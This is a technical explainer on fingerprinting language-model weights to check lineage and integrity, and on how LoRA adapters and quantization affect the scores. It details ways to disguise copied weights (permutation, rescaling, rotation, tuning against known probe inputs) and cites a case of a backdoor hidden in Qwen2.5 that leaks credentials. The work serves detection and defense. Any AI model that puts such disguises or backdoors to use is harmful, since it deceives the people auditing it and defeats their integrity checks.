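# How LoRA adapters and quantization limit weight fingerprinting, and why models behind an API cannot be checked by it

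## Fingerprints of model weights, and the two questions they are asked

A weight fingerprint is a short description of an AI model, computed from its parameters. Comparing it with the fingerprint of a known model, called the reference model, gives a similarity score, which is evidence of where the model came from or whether someone has altered it. This is useful because people retrain published language models, compress them or blend them with others, then upload the results under new names. Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a parent model is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

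How much an examiner can learn from a fingerprint depends on how the model has been modified and whether the examiner can access its weights. Two common modifications, adding a LoRA adapter and quantizing the weights, sometimes change a fingerprint only slightly. Many models run only on their provider's servers, where outsiders can send them questions but cannot read the weights.

### Weights, adapters and quantized copies

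A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in large matrices arranged in layers, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights, and at the usual 16 bits per weight its checkpoint takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. The model's architecture specifies the number of layers, the size of each matrix, and how the parts connect. Two models with the same architecture can have unrelated weights, because each training run starts from its own random numbers. Cisco, which has released an open-source tool for tracing model ancestry, notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. A configuration file therefore cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones.

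A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, inspect, modify and run. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually offers access through an online service.

People who download an open-weight model often want to change its behavior, and the standard way is to train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces the computing resources this takes. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. The adapter can stay in a separate file, which the serving software loads alongside the base model. The developer can also merge the adapter by adding the correction to the base weights, which leaves no separate file to reveal that an adapter was used.

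Quantization saves memory and computation by rounding a model's weights to a small set of values, which can be stored with fewer bits. Ideally, the model's behaviour stays much the same. One 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, fits in 4.4 gigabytes.

### From a score to a verdict

Comparing two fingerprints usually gives a score between 0 and 1, which counts as a match if it is above a chosen threshold. When the goal is to find copies, a false positive is an unrelated model that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a copy that scores below it.

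A test in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows how much a fingerprinting method's accuracy depends on the scores it gives unrelated models. The test applied a threshold of 0.5 to several methods, using 56 models from seven families. One method, REEF, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that models compute while processing an input. Its scores averaged 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs, and it classified every pair as related. A direct comparison of the weights averaged 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated pairs. It raised no false alarms, but it missed about one related pair in twelve and could not handle one common format of quantized model. The paper's own method made no errors, though its average for related pairs, 0.887, was the lowest of the three.

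The same point came up in a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs of models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

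One way to choose a threshold is to measure how high unrelated models score. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) score the reference model against independently trained models and use the highest score as the threshold. With *n* independent models, the chance that another unrelated model exceeds it is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so nineteen models would hold the risk to 5%. This guarantee requires the new model to be the same sort as those in the sample, and several fine-tunes of one base do not count as several independent models. Cisco uses a fixed threshold of 0.70 on its own combined score. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. Their program converts the evidence into a probability, declares a match only at 0.90 or above, and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive.

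Weight fingerprinting requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and usually to the model's internal activations. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the position of an auditor who can reach a model only through an API, the interface by which outside software sends inputs to a hosted model. That auditor sees only what the provider returns, such as generated text and sometimes output probabilities, and so cannot fingerprint the weights.

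Papers in this field use "fingerprint" in different ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, reserve it for characteristics a model already has and use "watermark" for a signal its owner embeds, but they note that some papers call embedded signals fingerprints too. Other papers use the word for a set of test questions with their expected answers. A weight fingerprint requires neither marking the model beforehand nor asking it questions.

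### Descent and identity

Suppose a company has tested an open-weight 7B model, found both its answers and its refusals acceptable, and approved only the 16-bit checkpoint that the developer published. It then encounters four suspect models. The first is a 4-bit copy of the approved model. The second is a copy with a merged adapter that changes what the model refuses to do. The third uses the unchanged base file, but the server loads a separate adapter with it. The fourth is an unrelated model with the same architecture.

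Two questions arise about each suspect model. The first is whether it derives from another model, which a lineage check tests. Thakur and Khoury consider two checkpoints related if they inherit weights from a common ancestor through operations such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging an adapter. Checkpoints that started from separate random weights are unrelated, even if they share an architecture, training data and outputs. By this definition, a distilled model, trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers, does not descend from that model. Thakur and Khoury's score is symmetric, so it can establish shared ancestry but not which model came first. A good lineage check has to work despite any changes made to the weights after they were copied.

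An integrity check tests whether a model is still the approved one, so it must detect any unauthorized modification. For a file on disk, the simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file does. A hash works well for confirming that a download matches the published file, but it can't establish a model's lineage, because even slight fine-tuning or rounding of the weights changes the hash.

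| Suspect | Does it descend from the approved model? | Is it still the approved model? |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | Yes | No |
| Copy with a merged adapter that alters its refusals | Yes | No |
| Untouched base file, served with a separate adapter | Yes | No, although the base file alone would pass |
| Unrelated model of the same architecture | No | No |

The 4-bit copy gets a "No" because the company has not approved it. The company could also test that copy and add it to the approved list, with its own reference fingerprint or hash. People decide whether a change is authorized, and the weights contain no trace of that decision. Any check of the untouched base file, including a hash, will correctly show no change, even though users receive answers from the base model and the adapter combined. An integrity check on a running system therefore has to cover everything the server loads.

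The two columns agree only on the unrelated model. For the other three, "defeating detection" means opposite things for a lineage check and an integrity check. Someone passing off the merged copy as original work has to push its similarity score below the lineage threshold. Someone trying to get the same file past the company's approval process needs the score to stay high, and doesn't have to do anything further if the fingerprint was designed to ignore fine-tuning.

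Published scores suggest that the second failure is easier to produce. Bin Adil and Aamir compare sampled weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its 16-bit parent, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Almost any threshold between those scores would show whether a model descends from the parent. But Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Meta's Llama-2-7B, scored 0.9998 against its own parent, higher than the 4-bit copy. The program identified the right parent but mislabeled the fine-tune as a quantized copy. The comparison is rough because the two cases involve different base models, but a threshold strict enough to reject that fine-tune would also have rejected the 4-bit copy.

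A fingerprint built on another principle has the same problem. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint that summarises how strongly certain weight matrices stretch their inputs in different directions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a raw text predictor, scored 1.0000 against its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. The 4-bit copy of that assistant scored 0.9256 against the original assistant, and the highest score for any unrelated pair was 0.2288. These scores are very good evidence of lineage. But a company that used them to check integrity would accept the retrained model and question the 4-bit copy, which is nearly the opposite of what it wants if it is worried about altered refusals.

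### Why most fingerprints serve lineage

The split between the two purposes is older than the current generation of language models. *VerIDeep* (2018) required a fingerprint sensitive to parameter changes, so that a customer who had uploaded a neural network to a cloud provider could later check whether it was intact. For image classifiers, *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) distinguished a "fragile fingerprint", which any modification should disturb, from a "robust fingerprint", which should survive modification. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) draws the same distinction between robust watermarks, which identify a model's copyright, and fragile ones, which detect alterations such as compression or backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

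Most published work on fingerprinting language models seeks fingerprints that survive changes to the model. In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) found extensive research on fingerprints for protecting ownership and described the detection of tampering as unexplored. Their own method detects tampering by querying the model, without reading its weights at detection time. Definitions in other papers also favor robustness. Liu and colleagues list fine-tuning and quantization among the ordinary changes that an identity check should survive. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a quantized or further-trained copy as a positive case, which the detector should match to its base model. So when a paper describes a weight fingerprint as "robust to LoRA and quantization", it is reporting success at identifying lineage. Anyone who needs an integrity check should treat that robustness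 as a warning that the fingerprint may miss those changes.

### Who needs which answer

Owners of open-weight models mostly ask about lineage, to find out whether someone has relabelled their model or broken its licence. They already have their own weights but need access to the suspect model's. *SELF* (2025) describes a verifier who gets temporary white-box access to both models during an investigation. An auditor with this access may have to answer either question, and needs to know which one before choosing a fingerprint or a threshold.

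Companies that download models need both answers. Descent matters because a model can inherit licence terms and security flaws from a parent its documentation never mentions, and because after an incident companies must work out which of their other models share the problem. Integrity matters because a modified copy can still appear competent. Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks. The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file is the one its developer published. The same article reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered model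 output project credentials when its trigger appeared. This is a real case similar to the merged copy in the example, since a lineage check would have correctly confirmed that the model descended from Qwen even though it had been tampered with.

Customers of hosted models mainly need integrity. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe how a dishonest provider can cut its costs by secretly replacing a strong model with a compressed or less accurate variant. Customers therefore have a direct interest in knowing which weights produced their answers, but they have only API access.

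## How a fingerprint is computed from weights

Published fingerprints range in size from a full copy of a model's weights to a list of eight numbers. The information a method leaves out determines which changes it doesn't detect. A cryptographic hash changes if any weight changes. Other fingerprints are unaffected by small adjustments to the weights, or by any reordering and rescaling that leaves the model's answers the same.

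### Hashes and signed manifests

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a fixed-length value, in this case 256 bits, from a file's bytes. The new hash has no visible relation to the old one whether someone slightly changes one weight or replaces the whole model, so an examiner can tell that the file changed but not by how much. The hash also depends on how the weights are stored, so saving identical weights in another format or splitting them across a different number of files produces different hashes.

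A published model usually consists of several files, and a hash alone does not show who published them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that deals with both problems. The publisher's software hashes every file in the bundle, which can include the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the words or word pieces a model works with). It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed the list, then hash the downloaded files and compare. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software library for model signing supports two hash functions,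 SHA-256 and BLAKE2, and can hash a file whole or in pieces.

### Comparing the weights directly

To measure the size of a change, a method has to compare the numbers themselves. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this by treating all of a model's weights as one long list, which defines a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. The paper found that this direction settles during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, and that later training barely moves it. Its simplest score, PCS, is the cosine similarity of two such lists **a** and **b**:

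PCS = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, and small adjustments spread over all the weights hardly affect it. Independently trained models score close to zero, because two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

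PCS has two practical drawbacks. Its reference fingerprint is the whole model, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* puts at 26,703 mebibytes for Llama-2-7B, or four bytes for each of seven billion weights. PCS also requires the matrices in the two models to line up entry by entry. Sheared-Llama, a smaller model made by cutting parts out of Llama-2-7B, scores about zero against the original.

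### The same model with its hidden units reordered

PCS also fails when someone rearranges a model's weights without changing what the model does. Such rearrangements depend on the structure of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embedding through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens using four matrices (query *Q*, key *K*, value *V* and output *O*), and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In its simplest form, a feed-forward block multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's hidden units.

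Take a tiny block with one input and two hidden units, where *W*₁ holds the weights 2 and −1 and *W*₂ holds 1 and 3. Its output is

φ(2*x*) · 1 + φ(−*x*) · 3

Swapping the hidden units only swaps the two terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every input. But the stored weights change from (2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 1), and the cosine similarity between those lists is 2/15, or about 0.13.

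The same trick works at any size. If *P* is a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, then

φ(*xW*₁*P*) *P*ᵀ*W*₂ = φ(*xW*₁) *PP*ᵀ*W*₂ = φ(*xW*₁) *W*₂

The first step holds because φ acts on each number separately, and the second because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. Someone disguising a copy can also reorder the columns of *Q* and *K* together, or the columns of *V* along with the rows of *O*. They can reorder the hidden dimension too (the positions in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer), as long as they do so consistently throughout the model, and none of these reorderings requires training.

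*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applied these reorderings to Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each reordered model with its original. The table gives PCS and ICS, a second score from *HuRef*.

| What was reordered | PCS, Qwen2.5-7B | PCS, Llama-3.1-8B | ICS, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 0.590 | 0.372 | 1.000 |
| Attention dimensions | 0.555 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
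| Hidden dimension | 0.474 | 0.043 | 1.000 |
| All three | 0.094 | 0.043 | 1.000 |

A reordered copy that computes the same function can therefore get nearly the same PCS as an unrelated model. PCS is also a poor integrity check, because it would flag a reordering that doesn't affect users.

ICS avoids the problem by comparing products of matrices in which the reordering cancels out. Let *E* be the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, one per row. For a given layer, *HuRef* computes three invariant terms:

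*E Q K*ᵀ *E*ᵀ,  *E V O E*ᵀ  and  *E W*₁ *W*₂ *E*ᵀ

If someone reorders the columns of *Q* and *K* by *P*, the product contains *QPP*ᵀ*K*ᵀ, which equals *QK*ᵀ. Reordering the hidden dimension changes *E* and the matrices next to it, but those changes also cancel. Each term is a square table with one row and one column per chosen token, so its entries mean the same thing however the model's internal dimensions are ordered. ICS is the cosine similarity of these tables. In the test above, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* used 4,096 rarely used tokens and the last two layers. The fingerprint takes up 384 mebibytes for a model of any size, which matches the size of six 4,096 by 4,096 tables at four bytes per entry.

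The products also cancel some kinds of rescaling, such as doubling *Q* and halving *K*. But ICS still compares individual entries, and enough further training will change them. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama-2-7B through Code Llama. It had about 700 billion tokens of further training, roughly the first 500 billion of them mostly code, and scored only 0.016 against Llama-2-7B.

### Fingerprints from singular values

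Spectral methods compare the singular values of weight matrices instead of their entries. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts, sorted from largest to smallest. Reordering or rotating the inputs and outputs changes which directions the matrix stretches but leaves its singular values the same.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that rotating, reordering or rescaling a weight matrix doesn't change the ratios between its singular values. If someone replaces a matrix *W* with *W*′ = *cPWR*, where *c* is a positive number and *P* and *R* are rotations or reorderings, then *W*′ᵀ*W*′ = *c*²*R*ᵀ(*W*ᵀ*W*)*R*. The eigenvalues of this product are the squares of the singular values of *W*′, and each is *c*² times the corresponding eigenvalue of *W*ᵀ*W*. A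 fingerprint that uses only the ratios, as the paper's does, is therefore unaffected. For each matrix, the paper's fingerprint uses the logarithms of the ratios between the larger eigenvalues to estimate how quickly they fall off, then checks whether two models rank their layers in the same order on this measure.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that multiplies attention matrices to get *QK*ᵀ and *VO* for every layer, then takes the singular values of each product. Using products protects the fingerprint if someone stretches *Q* unevenly and compensates in *K*, which would change the singular values of both matrices but leave *QK*ᵀ the same.

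To compare two layers, GhostSpec keeps only the largest singular values, with the cutoff set by an estimate of how many directions matter in each matrix. It rescales the remaining values to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between the two lists. Doing this for every pair of layers gives a table of distances. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment algorithm looks for the cheapest way to match the layers in order and charges a penalty for each layer it skips. The average distance *d* along the best match then becomes a similarity score:

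score = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − *τ*)))

Here *τ* is the distance at which the score is one half, and *k* sets how sharply the score falls near *τ*. A second version of GhostSpec averages the rescaled singular values within each layer and measures how closely the two models' averages rise and fall together with depth.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of GhostSpec on disguised copies of Llama-2-7B. A copy with rescaled weights scored 0.597 on PCS, and a reordered copy scored 0.386. Both copies scored 0.976 on the first version of GhostSpec, whose maximum score is slightly below 1, and 1.000 on the second.

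Wang and colleagues also applied GhostSpec to the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Pangu scored 0.93 against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 against a fine-tuned version of it. Both scores are high, but the same comparison gave 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no known connection. They describe the Pangu result as a potential link that needs further evidence, which seems right given the 0.78 score.

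### The GATE fingerprint

The fingerprint from He and colleagues, which scored a retrained Qwen2.5 model much higher than a 4-bit copy, reduces a model to eight numbers computed from one matrix per layer. Most recent models use a gated feed-forward block, in which an "up" matrix expands the input and a "gate" matrix controls how much of each expanded number passes through. A "down" matrix then shrinks the result back to the input's size. He and colleagues tried all three matrices and chose the gate, because the up matrix gave unrelated models higher scores and the down matrix gave related models less consistent ones.

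For each gate matrix, the method takes the largest *r* singular values *s*₁, …, *s*ᵣ, with *r* = 128 by default. It divides each by their sum, so that the results add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ᵣ)

Next it computes the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, and raises e to that power:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ᵣ ln *p*ᵣ),  *f* = e^*H*

The result, *f*, is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the matrix. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 6, 3 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The corresponding entropy terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which add up to 0.898, so *f* is e^0.898, or about 2.45. If the three values were equal, *f* would be exactly 3. If they were 98, 1 and 1, *f* would be about 1.12, because one direction would dominate. Doubling all three values doesn't change *f*, since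 the shares stay the same.

Each layer now has one number. The method divides the layers into eight consecutive groups of roughly equal size and averages *f* within each group, so it can compare models of different depths. A version of Mistral-7B cut from 32 layers to 26 still scored 0.920 against the original. Using more groups separated unrelated models better but made the fingerprint fragile. With sixteen groups, the lowest score for a modified copy fell from 0.911 to 0.032.

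The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight numbers. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the averages for group *k*, and *ā* and *b̄* are the means of the two lists, then

similarity = [Σ(*a*ₖ − *ā*)(*b*ₖ − *b̄*)]² / [Σ(*a*ₖ − *ā*)² · Σ(*b*ₖ − *b̄*)²]

The squared correlation measures whether the two models have the same pattern over depth. Adding a constant to all eight numbers, or multiplying them all by a constant, doesn't change it. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite patterns would count as a match. He and colleagues checked for this in 120 pairs of models and found a negative correlation in 23 of them, but never one as low as −0.9.

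The score compares only eight numbers from each model. Two lists of eight independent random numbers have an average squared correlation of one seventh, about 0.14, so a score of 0.2 is not evidence that two models are related. Unrelated models could also score high if their values of *f* happened to follow a similar curve over depth. And because the method uses only the gate matrix, it lacks the cancellation that protects GhostSpec. Someone could enlarge some of the matrix's inputs in the preceding normalization step and shrink the corresponding rows of the matrix to compensate, which would change the singular values without changing the model's outputs. He and colleagues tested a more direct attack on the gate weights and found that changes aimed at the strongest directions lowered the score much more than random changes of the same size.

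### Undoing the disguise first

An examiner can also work out the reordering and reverse it, instead of choosing a quantity that reordering can't affect. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked which changes a copier could make to the embeddings without affecting the model's behavior. The main constraint is RMSNorm, a normalization step before each attention and feed-forward block. It divides a list of numbers by its overall magnitude, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor called its gain. They prove that reordering the hidden dimension, flipping the signs of some of its entries and multiplying everything by a constant are all compatible with this step, as long as the copier adjusts the gains to match.

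AWM recovers the reordering and sign flips from the embeddings, then compares the *Q* and *K* matrices:

1. Find the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, and keep only those rows of the two embedding matrices.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one matrix and every column of the other. A column holds the values of one hidden dimension for all the shared tokens.
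3. Pair the columns one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, and a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.
4. Where a pair has a negative similarity, record a sign flip.
5. Apply the recovered order and signs to the *Q* and *K* matrices of the first model, compare them with those of the second, and average the scores over all layers.

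Suppose column 1 of the reference model has similarities of 0.02 and −0.97 with columns 1 and 2 of the suspect, and column 2 of the reference has similarities of 0.95 and 0.01. The algorithm pairs reference column 1 with suspect column 2, and reference column 2 with suspect column 1. It then flips the sign of one column in the first pair because their similarity is negative.

A copier can also rotate *Q* and *K* within a layer in ways that leave the attention calculation intact. Estimating those rotations would mean fitting a very large number of extra parameters, so AWM uses a similarity measure that ignores them, centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a matrix *X*, CKA first computes *XX*ᵀ, a table of how similar each row is to every other row. Rotating the columns by *U* leaves this table unchanged, because *XU*(*XU*)ᵀ = *XUU*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ. CKA then centers the tables of the two models and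 measures how well they agree. With *K̃* and *L̃* as the centered tables and tr(*K̃L̃*) as the sum of the products of their matching entries,

CKA = tr(*K̃L̃*) / √(tr(*K̃K̃*) · tr(*L̃L̃*))

A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from overall scale. AWM uses a corrected version of the formula that removes a bias toward high scores. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM solves a second assignment problem to pair the layers. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

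In principle, a copier could still disguise the weights in one way, by rotating the entire hidden dimension. The copier would first fold the gains into the matrices that follow, so that RMSNorm only divides by length. Rotations preserve length, so the outputs would not change. Each new column would be a mixture of many old ones, and pairing single columns could not undo that.

### Five signals in one tool

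Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* combines several simpler measurements. It computes five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What it reads | How it compares two models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | Embeddings of a set of anchor tokens | Finds the cosine similarity of every pair of anchors within each model, then correlates the two tables |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | The length of every token's embedding | Cosine similarity of two histograms of the lengths |
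| Norm Layer Fingerprint | The gains in the normalization layers, joined into one list | Cosine similarity |
| Layer Energy Profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Correlation of the two profiles over depth |
| WVC | A set of values for each layer | Cosine similarity, averaged over the layers the models share |

These signals tolerate different changes. Three of them would survive reordering the hidden dimension, because reordering does not affect the lengths of embeddings, the angles between them or the overall size of a layer. The Norm Layer Fingerprint would not, because it compares gains position by position. Whether WVC would survive depends on which of Cisco's descriptions is right. The kit's documentation calls it Weight Vector Correlation and describes a statistical summary of each layer, which reordering might well not change. Cisco's announcement calls it Weight-Value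 Cosine and describes a direct comparison of weights, which would have the same weakness as PCS.

The kit takes a weighted average of the five signals. If it cannot compute one, it increases the weights of the others. Cisco set the weights according to how well each signal separated related from unrelated models in a benchmark of 111 pairs. The accuracy figures in its announcement also come from a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, so they may somewhat overstate the kit's accuracy. The documentation labels an average above 0.75 a high-confidence match and one between 0.65 and 0.75 a weak match. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because independently trained models often share a tokenizer.

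The kit first compares the two models' configuration files, and if the architectures match closely enough, it reports a confirmed match without taking the weights into account. This saves time, but Cisco itself warns that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights. In the earlier example of a company with one approved model and four suspects, the kit could wrongly report that the unrelated model with the same architecture is related. Users should therefore check the five weight signals as well as the verdict. According to the description of Cisco's fingerprint database on Hugging Face, the scores are statistical evidence, not cryptographic proof.

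### Fingerprints that require running the model

Some white-box methods compare the activations that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two models the same 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer falsely. It records each model's activations at one layer, usually the eighteenth, in a matrix with one row per input, then compares the two matrices using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The score depends on which inputs produce similar activations in each model, so reordering or rescaling the activations doesn't change it, and the models can have hidden dimensions of different sizes.

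REEF's high scores for unrelated models have at least two causes, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* separates. One is a statistical bias that arises when each row has thousands of entries but there are only 200 rows. Unrelated rows are then nearly perpendicular, so each table *XX*ᵀ consists mostly of its diagonal, where every input is compared with itself, and any two such tables look alike. Unrelated random numbers scored 0.976 with 200 rows of 8,192 entries. A corrected formula that ignores the diagonals reduced this to 0.001.

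Unrelated language models also get high similarity scores because they learn similar things. Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated pretrained models had an average similarity of 0.69. When the researchers replaced the same models' weights with random values, the average fell to 0.46. Training on similar text evidently makes models group inputs in similar ways, and no correction to the formula can remove that similarity.

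The paper's alternative, TrFP, measures how the activations change from layer to layer. For each input, let **h**ₗ be the activations of the last token after *l* layers. TrFP computes three numbers at every layer:

- the relative size of the layer's update, ρₗ = ‖**h**ₗ₊₁ − **h**ₗ‖ / ‖**h**ₗ‖
- the change in that size since the previous layer, δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the starting point, *e*ₗ = ‖**h**ₗ₊₁ − **h**₀‖

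If a vector of activations has length 10 and a layer changes it by a vector of length 2, then ρ is 0.2. If ρ is 0.35 at the next layer, that layer's δ is the difference, 0.15. All three numbers depend only on lengths, which don't change when the activations are reordered. In practice, reordered models scored about 0.997 instead of exactly 1 because 16-bit arithmetic introduces small rounding errors.

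TrFP then subtracts the average over all inputs at each layer, which removes whatever the inputs have in common, and puts the three measures on the same scale. To compare two models, it matches layers by relative depth, computes the cosine similarity between the models' three numbers for each input, and averages the results. It uses 200 inputs by default. Results fluctuated with 10 or 20 inputs and stabilized at around 100 to 200. The fingerprint for Llama-2-7B takes 0.07 mebibytes.

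The owner has to keep the choice of inputs secret. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned two models to lower their TrFP scores on inputs the attacker knew. The scores on those inputs fell toward −1, the lowest possible value, while the scores on the owner's private inputs stayed above the 0.5 threshold.

To use REEF or TrFP, the examiner therefore needs the weight file, the tokenizer, software that implements the architecture correctly, enough memory to run the model, and a way to read its activations. Both models have to process the same inputs, so a stored reference fingerprint is useful only to someone who still has the inputs used to compute it. The examiner must also load any separate LoRA adapter that the server uses, because running the unmodified base file alone only reproduces the approved model's activations.

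## How a LoRA adapter changes a weight fingerprint

In the cases researchers have measured, merging a LoRA adapter changed most of the affected weights only slightly. Changes that small barely affect a fingerprint that compares weights entry by entry. They can affect fingerprints based on singular values more, depending on which directions the adapter changes. An adapter kept in a separate file leaves every fingerprint of the base weights unchanged.

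### The low-rank update

Let *W* be a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns. The adapter's two thin matrices are *B*, with *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) explain in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the adapted model uses *W* + Δ*W* in place of *W*, where

Δ*W* = (α/*r*)*BA*

and α is a fixed setting that controls the strength of the update. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

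The two thin matrices hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries. The adapter takes little storage, but merging it can change every entry of *W*, because the product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*. The low rank limits the pattern of the change. Every row of Δ*W* is a combination of the same 16 rows of *A*, so the update responds to at most 16 independent directions in its input.

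A LoRA adapter changes only the matrices its developer chooses to adapt, so a fingerprint computed only from other matrices stays the same. Many adapters modify only the query and value matrices. Merging one of these into the model doesn't change the GATE fingerprint, which uses only the gate matrices in the feed-forward blocks. Three of the five signals in Cisco's kit come from the embeddings and the normalization gains, which LoRA training commonly leaves frozen.

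### Effect on cosine similarity

The relative size of an update, δ, is ‖Δ*W*‖ / ‖*W*‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The cosine similarity between the original and the adapted matrix is

cos = *W* · (*W* + Δ*W*) / (‖*W*‖ ‖*W* + Δ*W*‖)

where the dot product works entry by entry, as in PCS. Suppose the update is orthogonal to *W*, so that *W* · Δ*W* = 0. The numerator is then ‖*W*‖². By Pythagoras, ‖*W* + Δ*W*‖ equals ‖*W*‖√(1 + δ²), which gives

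cos = 1 / √(1 + δ²) ≈ 1 − δ²/2

Orthogonality is a reasonable assumption in a space of 16.8 million dimensions, and the assumption matters little for small updates. If δ is below 1, the lowest cosine an update of size δ can produce is √(1 − δ²). At δ = 1%, this is 0.99995, the same value to five decimal places as for an orthogonal update.

| Relative size of the update | Cosine similarity to the original |
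|---|---|
| 0.009% | 0.999999996 |
| 0.1% | 0.9999995 |
| 1% | 0.99995 |
| 2% | 0.9998 |
| 10% | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.707 |

Real adapters appear to fall near the top of this table. *Memorization* (2025) reconstructed all 560 update matrices from adapters for a Llama model and found that the vast majority of the changes were small compared with the weights they modified.

Some useful adapters barely change a model's weights. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 to make fewer small mistakes in long coding tasks. Their update had a norm of 0.1231, or 0.009% of the norm of the weights it modified (about 1,354). Rounding during the merge then discarded about two thirds of the update. The released model still scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agentic coding, up from 60.7 for the original.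 An adapter can therefore change a model's behavior substantially while changing the cosine similarity between its weights and the original's only in the ninth or tenth decimal place.

The same formula gives the size of an update from the cosine similarity. Nous-Hermes, the fine-tune of Llama-2-7B that scored 0.9998 against its parent, must have moved by roughly 2% if its changes were orthogonal to the original weights. An orthogonal update would have to be 1.7 times as large as the weights to bring the similarity down to 0.5. An ordinary adapter therefore doesn't hide a copied model from a direct comparison of weights, and its changes are almost invisible to someone using that comparison to check whether a model has been altered.

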